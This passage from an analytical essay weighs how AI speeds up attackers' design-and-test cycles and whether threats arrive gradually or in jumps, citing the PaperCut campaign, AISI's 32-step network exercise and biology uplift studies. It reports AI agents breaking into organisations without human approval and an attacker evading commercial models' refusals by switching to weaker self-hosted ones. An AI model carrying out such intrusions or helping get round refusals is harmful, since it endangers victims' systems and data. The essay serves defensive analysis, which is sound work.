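The term 1 − f is the share of the time that AI does not shorten. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. The last column of the table applies it to the earlier example of an attacker who gains 10% per monthly cycle, which doubles the threat every 7.3 months.

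| Share of the cycle that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share runs 10 times faster | Speed-up if that share takes no time | Doubling time with a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 4.0 months |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times | 2.0 months |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times | 1.1 months |

If AI speeds up only half of the design and testing cycle, even an infinitely fast model can at most double the pace. Further improvements to the model then matter less than changes in the other half.

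The remaining half may be human work. Unit 42, a threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker's AI system found targets and started attacks by itself, but the confirmed impact came from manual exploitation. A faster model would have found more targets, but the attacker could have exploited only a limited number by hand.

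### Software tests and laboratory tests

Software suits rapid iteration unusually well. A test often takes minutes and uses only computing time, and the attacker can run many at once. Biological tests are slower because cells and chemical reactions take time, and someone has to order and prepare materials and maintain the equipment.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues measured improvement through repeated design and testing in legitimate research. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and set it to find cheaper recipes for making a standard test protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed each batch of recipes, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The system completed six rounds in six months and reached a cost of $422 per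 gram, 40% below the lowest published cost of $698.

A round took about a month, although each reaction was meant to take only 20 hours, less than 3% of that time, so faster reactions alone would have saved little time. During those months, people also reformulated some of the stock solutions, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and improved the preparation of the cell extract.

The laboratory compensated for slow rounds by testing many recipes in each. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different recipes, while the figure in OpenAI's summary is more than 36,000. In the formula for iterative growth, testing more recipes at once raises the gain per cycle but does not shorten the cycle. It is uncertain how much of the 40% came from iteration, because cost and yield both improved sharply in the fourth round, after the researchers had given GPT-5 internet access and the paper reporting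 the previous record, and had also improved the DNA template. Smith and colleagues work for OpenAI and Ginkgo, which both have a commercial interest in the result.

Some physical tests are fast. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an American materials laboratory that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours. It made light-emitting crystals in tiny flowing droplets and measured their optical properties automatically. The speed of testing depends on how soon an accurate measurement is available, and a crystal's brightness can be measured almost at once.

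The physical step also isn't always the slowest. AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL* reports that scientists and engineers at an American national laboratory can spend weeks working out how a robot should carry out an experiment. The laboratory has built an AI system to do this planning. If two weeks of planning precede a one-day experiment, planning ten times faster shortens the cycle from 15 days to 2.4. So AI could greatly speed up some laboratory work even if the physical step takes just as long.

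Rapid rounds of design and testing help only if they keep yielding new information. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, a review, describes an automated system whose share of successful designs rose from about 60% to 65% and then 70% over three rounds. The final enzyme reduced errors in DNA sequencing by 37% compared with a commercial one. The reviewers take this as a hint that automation may offset the diminishing returns common in such work, but returns could easily diminish after the third round. According to another review, *High-throughput yeast engineering in biofoundries*, the early successes were in narrow tasks such as improving enzymes, and engineering whole cells is the next step. A biological weapon would depend on how a whole organism behaves, so success with enzymes is weak evidence about that threat. These laboratories also buy their supplies openly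 and employ trained staff, whereas a terrorist group would have to hide its work.

A propagandist can send out a message within seconds, but its persuasive effect is hard to measure. If one version of a message wins over 50% of readers and another wins over 52%, reliably detecting the difference would take a survey of nearly 10,000 people for each version. A fraudster's results are much easier to measure, because the victim either pays or doesn't.

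### The PaperCut campaign

The best-documented case of rapid iteration by an attacker is the 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program. The campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries, and GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, identified 395 organisations among the victims. PaperCut's maker published a security warning on 27 August. Four days later, an attacker started from an empty workspace and broke into a first real victim in just under four hours. The next day, the attacker used hundreds of AI agents to break into 11 organisations within 26 seconds.

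GreyNoise saw the attacker use this access to take administrator control of the wider network at only 12 organisations, about 3% of those identified. This took between five minutes and about two and a half hours, but the attacker left many other victims alone for days. In at least one case, a firewall that filters web traffic stopped the attack.

A second investigation, Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, draws on files that the attacker left exposed online. The files show that each run served as a test, and its failures guided changes to the next version of the tools. Blackpoint concluded that AI mainly reduced the human effort involved and that the technique itself was not new.

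The files also contain a summary of 291 failed attempts, 161 of which had failed in the same way. Such attempts are far from independent, so repeating them unchanged would have achieved little. But an attacker who can revise the tools can benefit from shared failures, since a single correction might turn many of the 161 into successes. The formula for repeated attempts treats p as fixed, so it doesn't account for iteration raising p.

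The campaign is strong evidence that an attacker with AI agents can complete many cycles in a day when feedback is quick and clear. It is weaker evidence about how much AI added, because nobody ran the same campaign without AI, and investigators are more likely to find a campaign that compromises hundreds of systems than one that fails. The campaign was probably not an isolated case. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes a separate discovery that Google announced in November 2026. Google's investigators found a system of AI agents on a server that also held stolen data. The system was configured to prepare and carry out attacks without a human approving each one, though the investigators did not show that all its attacks worked.

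### Making attackers learn more slowly

If attackers improve by learning from each attempt, defenders can benefit by making that learning slower or less reliable. One way is to withhold clear feedback. For example, a login page can show the same error whether the username or the password is wrong, so that a thief can't use it to confirm which usernames exist. Decoy systems go further by creating false positives. If nine in ten of the systems an attacker breaks into are decoys, the attacker has to examine ten on average to find a real one.

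Hiding feedback from attackers also harms honest people. A customer whose bank declines a payment without explanation doesn't know how to fix the problem, and vague error messages slow down the engineers who maintain a system. Decoys need staff to run them. Defenders also can't hide some kinds of feedback. For example, a thief always knows whether the money has arrived.

Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, cutting an attacker from 1,000 attempts to 100 reduces the chance of at least one success from 63% to about 10%. In the October campaign, successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours of probing, so websites that cut off suspicious visitors early might have escaped. However, limits can lock out legitimate users who forget their passwords, and an attacker can lock someone out on purpose by repeatedly entering wrong passwords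 for their account. A website also cannot limit tests that attackers run on their own copy of its software.

AI developers can also restrict attempts by having their models refuse requests for help with hacking. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that commercial models repeatedly refused such requests from one attacker, who then switched to weaker models running on rented hardware. The refusals evidently did not stop the campaign, since investigators confirmed several breaches, but using a weaker model probably lowers the chance that each attempt works. Refusals can also delay security professionals, who make similar requests when they test systems with permission.

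In biology, the natural place to intervene is access to physical testing. Laboratories that run experiments for hire can check their customers' identities and review their requests. Even in the Swedish yeast project, people checked the experimental plans for safety. A two-day review would lengthen a month-long round like GPT-5's by only about 7%, but it would extend a 12-hour session like that at PoLARIS to 60 hours. Reviewers could reduce the burden by exempting plainly harmless work. New companies and small universities would still find it harder than well-known institutions to prove their good faith, and these reviews cannot stop a government or group that has its own laboratory.

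Defenders can also change their defences before attackers have finished learning how to beat them. Suppose attackers improve by 10% per cycle and each change of defence wipes out everything they have learned. If the defences change every six months, attackers with monthly cycles never exceed about 1.8 times their starting level, but attackers with weekly cycles reach about 12 times. The right interval therefore depends on the attacker's cycle length, which the defender may not know. In practice, a change would wipe out only part of what attackers have learned, because general skill carries over.

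Changes of this kind are easy to make when users don't see them, as when a bank alters its rules for flagging suspicious payments. Otherwise, staff have to learn new procedures, and other software may stop working. A hurried change may also have flaws. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) reports that PaperCut's maker released emergency patches on 28 August and a second set later the same day. Outside researchers found several ways around the patches, along with another flaw.

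### Shortening the defender's cycle

Defenders also work in a cycle, and its slowest stage matters just as much. PaperCut's maker had a patch ready one day after its first warning. But Help Net Security also reports that the security company Huntress found 47% of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations it tracked were running versions so old that no patch existed for them. Writing patches faster would not have helped those customers, because they first had to upgrade.

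The slowest-stage formula shows how easily a defender can spend money on speeding up the wrong stage. Suppose a hospital needs 20 days to protect itself after a warning. The supplier takes one day to write the patch, and the hospital takes 19 to test it, approve it and find a time to install it. An AI tool that writes patches ten times faster would save less than a day. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) recommends that company boards track how long patches take to reach their systems, which would at least reveal the hospital's 19-day delay.

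Faster patching cannot help when attackers start first. According to figures from the research company VulnCheck, cited by GreyNoise, attackers exploited about 29% of the flaws on VulnCheck's 2025 list of known exploited vulnerabilities on or before the day the flaws were published. Attackers had also used the PaperCut flaws before the first warning. For such cases, Eurasia Review recommends temporary restrictions that an organisation has approved in advance, so that nobody has to arrange a meeting to approve them during an attack. PaperCut's maker advised a restriction of this kind, telling customers to allow web access only from trusted addresses. Such restrictions take effect quickly, but employees and students connecting from other addresses may lose a service they need, even if no attack comes.

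Military planners have a much longer cycle to shorten. Generous and colleagues describe defence planning in terms of how fast a country's own weapons programmes move compared with the science available to its rivals. They note that even modest changes to an American nuclear warhead typically take a decade, long enough for an adversary to complete 120 monthly rounds of testing. They want the national laboratories to run large numbers of AI agents to find dangerous ideas before rivals use them. They guess that adversaries already search for military breakthroughs on this scale, or soon will, but no public evidence supports this.

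Zhuo and colleagues recommend something similar for cybersecurity. They want defenders to build AI agents that can attack, use them to find weaknesses in their own systems and repair those first. Defenders could then try attacks as easily as criminals can, and they would know their own systems better than outsiders do. Because such agents would be dangerous in the wrong hands, Zhuo and colleagues would confine them to closed, audited test networks and pass the findings to agents built only for defence. Independent researchers and small firms might then have to wait for access to the best tools. The confinement would also have to be secure, because anyone who stole such an agent could run it on other people's systems as often as they liked.

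## The view that threats arrive in jumps

Attackers who improve by repeated testing leave evidence of their progress, such as the 291 failed attempts in the PaperCut files. Some analysts worry more about threats that would give no such warning. They think a threat can stay low for years and then, after one discovery or one new model, rise more in a month than in the previous decade. Defenders who had planned based on past attacks would then be badly underprotected.

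### One discovery

The best-known argument for this view is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, so a civilisation that keeps drawing has to hope the urn contains no black ball.

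Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. The physicist who discovered this could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. A ban on nuclear research would have made students wonder about the reason for it, and some would have worked it out. Governments could not have confiscated every pane of glass, and the first cities would have been destroyed before anyone found a defence.

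The hypothesis generalises this story. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

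A more destructive attack can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

He also argues that reducing the number of would-be mass killers would help surprisingly little. Halving it might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. If the number of attackers needed for devastation could lie anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, it is unlikely to fall in the narrow range where halving the number of would-be killers would prevent devastation.

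Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computers or anything else. That objection is strong against anyone who claims a rising trend but weaker against Bostrom, because his black ball would not show up in a trend until someone had drawn it. Generous and colleagues see no sign so far that AI lets individuals or small groups threaten a nation's survival, though they add that this may reflect only the current state of the technology.

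### Jumps in capability, access and harm

A jump in capability happens when a new model can do something that earlier models could not. A jump in access happens when many more people become able to use an existing capability. A jump in harm is a sudden rise in the damage attackers do. Any of the three can happen without the others.

Models capable of hacking provided examples of the first two in April 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as showing some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute's testing began. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, but on 30 April the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable, was already generally available. More people could therefore use roughly the same capability.

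A gradual widening of access can also produce an abrupt rise in risk. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder if it were easy, whatever the punishment. If the rate is exactly one in a million, and is the same among people with the necessary skills, then a group of 10,000 people able to carry out an attack has about a 1% chance of including at least one who would. The chance is about 10% for 100,000 people, 63% for a million, and nearly 100% for ten million. Most of the increase in risk comes between 100,000 people and ten million, even though access grows tenfold at every step.

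Harm can jump while capability and access stay the same. For example, a gang that has secretly had access to a hospital supplier's systems for a year can suddenly decide to encrypt them. It is also common for capability to jump without any change in harm, as when a model gains a dangerous skill that no criminal ever uses.

### Smooth progress and sudden success

Steady improvement in a model's skills can make a whole attack possible quite suddenly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is then

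**p^32**

| Success per step | Longest chain completed at least half the time | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 steps | 0.08% |
| 90% | 6 steps | 3% |
| 95% | 13 steps | 19% |
| 97% | 22 steps | 38% |
| 99% | 68 steps | 72% |

In an attack with many steps, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% hardly changes the attacker's prospects, but a slightly smaller improvement, from 90% to 99%, turns an attack that almost always fails into one that usually works.

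*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this arithmetic to explain why models' time horizons can keep doubling while their gains on short tasks shrink. If p is the chance of completing each step, the longest chain a model completes half the time is roughly ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which grows very fast as p approaches 1. The same progress can therefore appear as steady doubling in chain length and as a jump in the success rate on a long task. If that length doubles from 4 steps to 8, 16, 32 and 64, the chance of completing a 32-step attack goes from 0.4% to 6%, 25%, 50% and 71%. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated before these models, going from 0.4% to 50% would take about 14 months.

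The formula leaves out self-correction, which could make the change even more abrupt. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of steps, always detects its failures, and can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success. Its success rate per step becomes 99%, and its chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 72%, although its underlying skill has not changed. In practice, some failures would recur on the second try, and others would alert the defender.

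Real models also don't have a constant success rate. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a task that needed no planning. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but the best in one set of tests still fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models made more mistakes when the text they were given included their own earlier mistakes. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. Among those, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while the next best model managed 432.

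Adding up numbers is far easier than attacking a network, and newer models still do worse on long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), an October test of building working 3D scenes from code, found that GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of 13-step tasks was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The drop was much smaller when the same model ran inside OpenAI's Codex coding tool. Better software around a model might therefore produce a jump without any change to the model.

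### The 32-step network exercise

AISI has built a simulated attack of this length, called "The Last Ones", which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A model has to work through 32 steps, from scouting a company's network of about 20 machines to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

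Someone who counted only completed attacks would have seen no working attacker in February and one in April. The average number of steps completed suggests a large improvement, but a much smaller change than that. If all the steps were equally hard, an average of 16 would correspond to a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6%. The failure rate per step would have roughly halved in two months, from 4.7% to 2.4%.

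The equal-step model also predicts a 22% chance of finishing for Opus 4.6 and a 46% chance for Mythos Preview. Both finished less often than that, perhaps because the later steps are harder, but ten attempts each are too few to be sure. Even if the two AI models were equally good, there would be about a one in ten chance that all three successes in their combined twenty attempts came from Mythos Preview. The difference in average steps is better evidence of improvement than the three completed runs.

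The exercise is easier than a real attack because the model begins with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and actions that would set off security alerts carry no penalty. However, the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt probably held the models back. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own, but says it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

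AI attackers succeed much less often against active defence. In tests reported in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), they succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended networks, but only 0% to 55% of the time when AI agents defended the network. In one military scenario, the defending agent contained the attack before it had compromised any of 15 machines. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that leading models were far from reliable at carrying out attacks from start to finish. Their results varied widely between runs, and they struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in.

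### Forecasts that would have missed

Generous and colleagues use three historical cases, including protein folding, to argue that threats arrive in jumps. For each case, they ask what an analyst in 2010 or 2015 would have predicted by assuming that progress would continue at the same rate.

| Problem | Earlier rate of progress | What AI achieved | When the earlier rate would have reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
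| Protein structure | Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from 14% to 32% in 22 years | Nearly matched experiments | 2070s |
| Weather simulation | Computing speed doubled every 18 months | A 45,000-fold speed-up | 2045 |
| New materials | About 2,500 stable compounds a year | Nearly 400,000 compounds | After more than a century |

The arithmetic is right, but the size of each jump depends heavily on which trend the forecaster extends. The protein forecast is a straight line through two points, and it reaches about 80% accuracy in 2075. An exponential curve through the same points doubles every 18 years and reaches 80% in about 2040. AlphaFold succeeded in 2020, 55 years earlier than the straight line predicts and about 20 years earlier than the exponential curve does.

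The weather forecast allows for faster hardware but not for better methods. It also compares a conventional model, which solves physical equations, with the AI system FourCastNet, which imitates patterns in past weather data. The 45,000-fold gain is in speed, not forecast quality. The materials figure counts compounds that a computer predicted would be stable, most of which nobody had made. A count of new materials in use would have shown a much smaller jump, or none.

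Generous and colleagues also chose their three examples in hindsight, and all three are successes. A fair test would take a list of problems drawn up in 2010 and count how many saw a jump in progress. They know of no AI breakthrough that has undermined American military superiority. Their cases do show that an analyst with good data and a sensible method can be wrong by decades.

Even people who understand a system well can overlook a factor that changes the outcome. Bostrom recounts that scientists expected the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would not contribute to the explosion, did. More data on earlier tests might not have corrected that error.

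### Whether 2026 brought a jump

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's earlier trends for hacking tasks, but AISI does not know whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Suppose a model's time horizon is four times what a trend with a 4.7-month doubling time predicted. If the break is isolated, defenders would be 9.4 months behind their plans and would stay that far behind. If a faster trend has started, they would fall further behind with every new model.

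The measurements cannot settle this because the test is almost too easy for the models. AISI's longest hacking task takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can tell that the model's time horizon is long but cannot tell how long.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus says he thinks people have overreacted to METR's chart of time horizons on software tasks, where Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours. He objects that the chart counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time, and that software is only one kind of work. Citing a graph by Ramez Naam, he says Mythos Preview was not far off the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. He also suspects that much of the recent progress comes from tools such as code interpreters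 and not from the models alone.

His point about the 50% success rate is fair for METR's chart but does not apply to AISI's measurements, which use 80%. The broad index is better evidence for his view. AISI's reading of METR's software data also supports it, because including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0.

Marcus and AISI can both be right, since a broad index can hide a jump in one skill. If hacking made up a tenth of an index and a model's hacking score doubled while its other scores stayed the same, the index would rise by only 10%. The hacking tests should therefore matter more to a bank worried about intrusions, and the index to a government asking whether the overall pace of AI progress has changed. A model that owes its hacking success to a code interpreter is still a threat to companies, because attackers can use one too.

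Later evidence is inconclusive. In its July comparison of open and closed models, AISI still called the April results some of the largest jumps it had seen, but did not say that a new trend had begun. METR's November update found continued exponential growth in some abilities, which fits either reading.

### Jumps that come from scoring

Researchers had a similar argument about earlier language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models' results could not predict such abilities.

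Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the sharpness often came from the scoring. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit sum right 60% of the time gets the whole answer right about 8% of the time. At 95% per digit, that rises to about 77%. A test that gives no credit for a partly correct answer therefore shows a leap where the model has improved gradually. When Schaeffer and colleagues used scores that gave partial credit, most of the leaps disappeared.

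This explanation does not cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large sets of exam questions by the probability that models gave to the right answer. Performance still rose sharply only after the models' general prediction error fell below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, whatever the scoring method. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

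The dispute matters less to someone defending a network than it seems to, because some harms are all-or-nothing. A thief who gets through nine of a vault's ten locks leaves with nothing. Partial credit would show the thief improving smoothly from five locks to nine, but the bank would still lose everything at once when the tenth lock opened. Better scoring cannot remove that threshold, but it can warn the bank that the thief is close to it. In AISI's exercise, no attacks were completed, so the warning came from the average of 16 steps.

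Many harms do not have a single threshold. An intruder who stops at step 22 of 32 may already have found data worth stealing. Fraud does not require such a long chain of steps, so losses from it are more likely to rise gradually as models improve.

### Defences that need no forecast

If nobody can predict when a jump will come or what form it will take, defenders need measures that work without that knowledge. One is spare capacity, though it looks like waste in an ordinary month. The team in the earlier example can patch one software flaw a day while 0.8 new ones arrive. Suppose a new model makes flaws easier to find, and 1.6 arrive each day for a month before the rate returns to 0.8. The team ends the month with a backlog of 18 flaws and needs another 90 days to clear it. With 20% more capacity, the backlog would be 12 flaws, and the team would clear it in 30 days.

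Resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover, also helps whatever the method of attack. A hospital that can restore its records from backups in two days suffers far less disruption than one that needs twenty, whether the intruder used a stolen password or a previously unknown flaw. Attackers know this, so backups have to be kept out of their reach. Restoring from backups also doesn't undo the theft of data.

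Some protection against intrusion works in the same general way. If monitoring gives the defender a 5% chance of catching and expelling the attacker at each of 32 steps, an attacker who would otherwise succeed 72% of the time succeeds only 14% of the time. The defender doesn't have to know which steps the attacker will take, as long as the monitoring covers behaviour common to most intrusions, such as one machine suddenly contacting many others. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended similarly basic measures: installing updates, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping thorough logs.

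In biology, filtering indoor air reduces the spread of an airborne pathogen whether or not anyone has identified it. Generous and colleagues mention a distributed system for producing countermeasures quickly, but this would take longer to help because scientists must identify a threat before they can design a drug or vaccine. Bostrom suggests measures for the period when a dangerous technique still requires specialised equipment, such as background checks on staff in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that buyers do not need their own machines. These measures would fail against a truly easy method. He thinks only extremely effective policing and global governance would be enough in that case, and he imagines a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He says almost nothing about the dangers of such a system. Its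 misuse by a government could itself be a catastrophe, and the case for building it rests on a technology that may not exist.

Less drastic responses can wait for a trigger, as long as people have agreed on it beforehand. A power company might decide that when any model completes a test like The Last Ones, it will disconnect remote access to its control systems until it has reviewed them. An earlier trigger would give it more time. One set at an average of 16 steps would have gone off with Opus 4.6 in February, about two months before a model finished the exercise. But earlier triggers also produce more false alarms, and each one makes managers less willing to act on the next. Waiting for the first completed attack can miss a capable model, since one that finishes 20% of the time will fail all ten attempts in about one test out of nine. The test also needs repeating between releases, because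 the improvement from 3 completed attacks to 6 came from a newer version of a model that AISI had already tested.

Exploratory testing aims to find the jump before an attacker does. Generous and colleagues propose that the national laboratories run large-scale searches for this purpose. They argue that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents might discover, so the only way to know is to run them. They hope to do this after a powerful model is created but before it is widely available. But a laboratory that found a black ball would have the same problem as Bostrom's physicist, who cannot warn people of the danger without telling them that it exists. The case for such searches is strongest in cybersecurity, where the searcher can often fix the flaws it finds, and much weaker for pathogens, where a discovery may have no remedy for years.

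### Paying before the event

Generous and colleagues acknowledge that governments and companies have always been reluctant to spend money on threats that may never occur. This reluctance is partly justified. Hanson compares planning around extreme scenarios to the legal maxim that bad cases make bad law. Money spent on an imagined catastrophe cannot be spent on the frauds and break-ins that happen every day, and anyone can imagine more catastrophes than a budget can cover.

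The evidence cannot show whether a particular precaution is worth its price. Suppose a hospital could spend $500,000 a year on preparations that would save it $10 million if a jump came. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of a jump is above 5% a year. The hospital has no way to show that the chance is that high, and ruling it out from experience, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take 59 years without a jump.

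A better reply is to choose precautions that are useful even if no jump comes. Backups also protect against burst pipes, failed disks and ordinary ransomware. If the hospital's preparations save it $400,000 a year in losses from such incidents, their net cost is $100,000 a year, and a 1% yearly chance of a jump is enough to justify them. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024) similarly recommends that governments build up expert staff, access to information and tools for monitoring AI, because these are useful whether progress is steady or uneven.

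Leicht also explains why a quiet period is a bad reason to stop preparing. If progress in AI stalled, politicians would relax and stop believing the people who had warned them. Meanwhile, computing power would keep getting cheaper and more businesses would depend on AI. When progress resumed, developers could use the computing power that had become affordable, and the new systems would spread quickly through businesses already using AI. He therefore advises people who want more preparation to admit that progress may stall, so that a stall does not discredit them.

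This reply does not cover defences that bring no benefit in an ordinary year, such as a stockpile of protective suits for a pathogen that nobody has made, or a team of engineers on standby for an attack on the power grid. Advocates have to argue that the event is likely enough or terrible enough to justify the spending, and funders have to decide without a record to check that argument against.

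## Whether growing capability becomes growing harm

The doubling times and jumps in the previous sections come mostly from tests of AI models. Some analysts extrapolate from these tests to future harm. Others expect harm to lag behind capability, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials, often accomplices, and a victim with weak defences. Evidence on which view is right is patchy. Many cyberattacks have been recorded, but few comparisons have been made of attackers with and without AI. In biology, there has been one large laboratory trial and no known AI-enabled attack.

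### Cyberattacks

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations. They conclude that AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks, mainly through familiar methods, but that its effect on the number of attacks is unknown. The table gives their judgement of trends between 2024 and 2025 and of AI's part in them.

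| Threat | Trend | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Rising | Very likely |
| Influence operations | Steady at a high level | Likely |
| Theft of data and passwords | Rising | Limited, probably secondary to other causes |
| Development of attack tools | Rising | Some, probably secondary to other causes |

These judgements concern attacks, not victims' losses. They also rest largely on reports by security companies, which can seldom tell whether AI or something else caused a rise. One company reported that identity-based attacks, in which the attacker uses someone else's login, rose 32% in the first half of 2025, but said only that the rise "may reflect" attackers' growing use of AI.

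Better detection can also look like growth. Suppose attackers break into 1,000 companies every year, and investigators discover 20% of the break-ins one year and 30% the next. The recorded total rises from 200 to 300 with no increase in actual break-ins. If the investigators also learn to recognise AI-written code, and so attribute 30% of recorded cases to AI in the second year, up from 15% in the first, recorded AI-enabled break-ins triple from 30 to 90. Records can also miss real growth if AI helps attackers cover their tracks. Break-ins could double while the share that investigators discover halves, and the recorded total would stay the same.

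AI developers can observe the misuse of their own models more directly. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Over the same period, users asked somewhat less often for help building malware and more often for help with tasks inside networks they had apparently already entered.

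The score is the sum of the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added these instead of multiplying them so that an account could score highly even with no known victim. That is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but the average score could rise without any rise in harm. The study is therefore better evidence of what attackers try to do with AI than of how much harm they cause.

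The sample is also far from random, because it contains only people who used Anthropic's models, were caught by Anthropic, and left enough detail for the analysts to classify. An attacker running an open-weight model on rented hardware would not appear in it. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but in principle it could explain the entire rise. If Anthropic became about two and a half times better at catching the riskier users, relative to the rest, their share would go from 33% to 56% even if the users themselves hadn't changed. Guru and colleagues also claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a sample chosen for its level of detail can't support that claim.

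The maximum score of 100 went to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. According to Guru and colleagues, the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, carried out many stages of the attack by itself. The group's techniques were not unusual, and it used 30 of them, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. It stood out because it had built software that let the model link the stages and choose what to do next.

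This case calls for caution. The account comes from the company whose model the attackers used, and Bengio and colleagues attribute the figure of 80–90% for AI's share of the work to that company. If "work" means working time, automation on that scale would let the same people run at most five to ten times as many operations, but the figure doesn't show that they did. Spies also broke into government networks long before language models existed, so this group might have succeeded without one.

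The PaperCut campaign is better documented because outside investigators counted the compromised systems, although a system can be compromised without causing a loss. Other cyber evidence is less directly tied to harm. The 32-step network exercise measures capability, and most of Murray and colleagues' uplift estimates came from a language model.

### Biology

In biology, the main dispute is how much of the models' capability becomes uplift. Models now outperform most specialists on written tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), which combines biology with programming tasks, leading AI agents match or exceed human experts.

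Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured uplift only for work done on a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were getting less out of the models than they could have.

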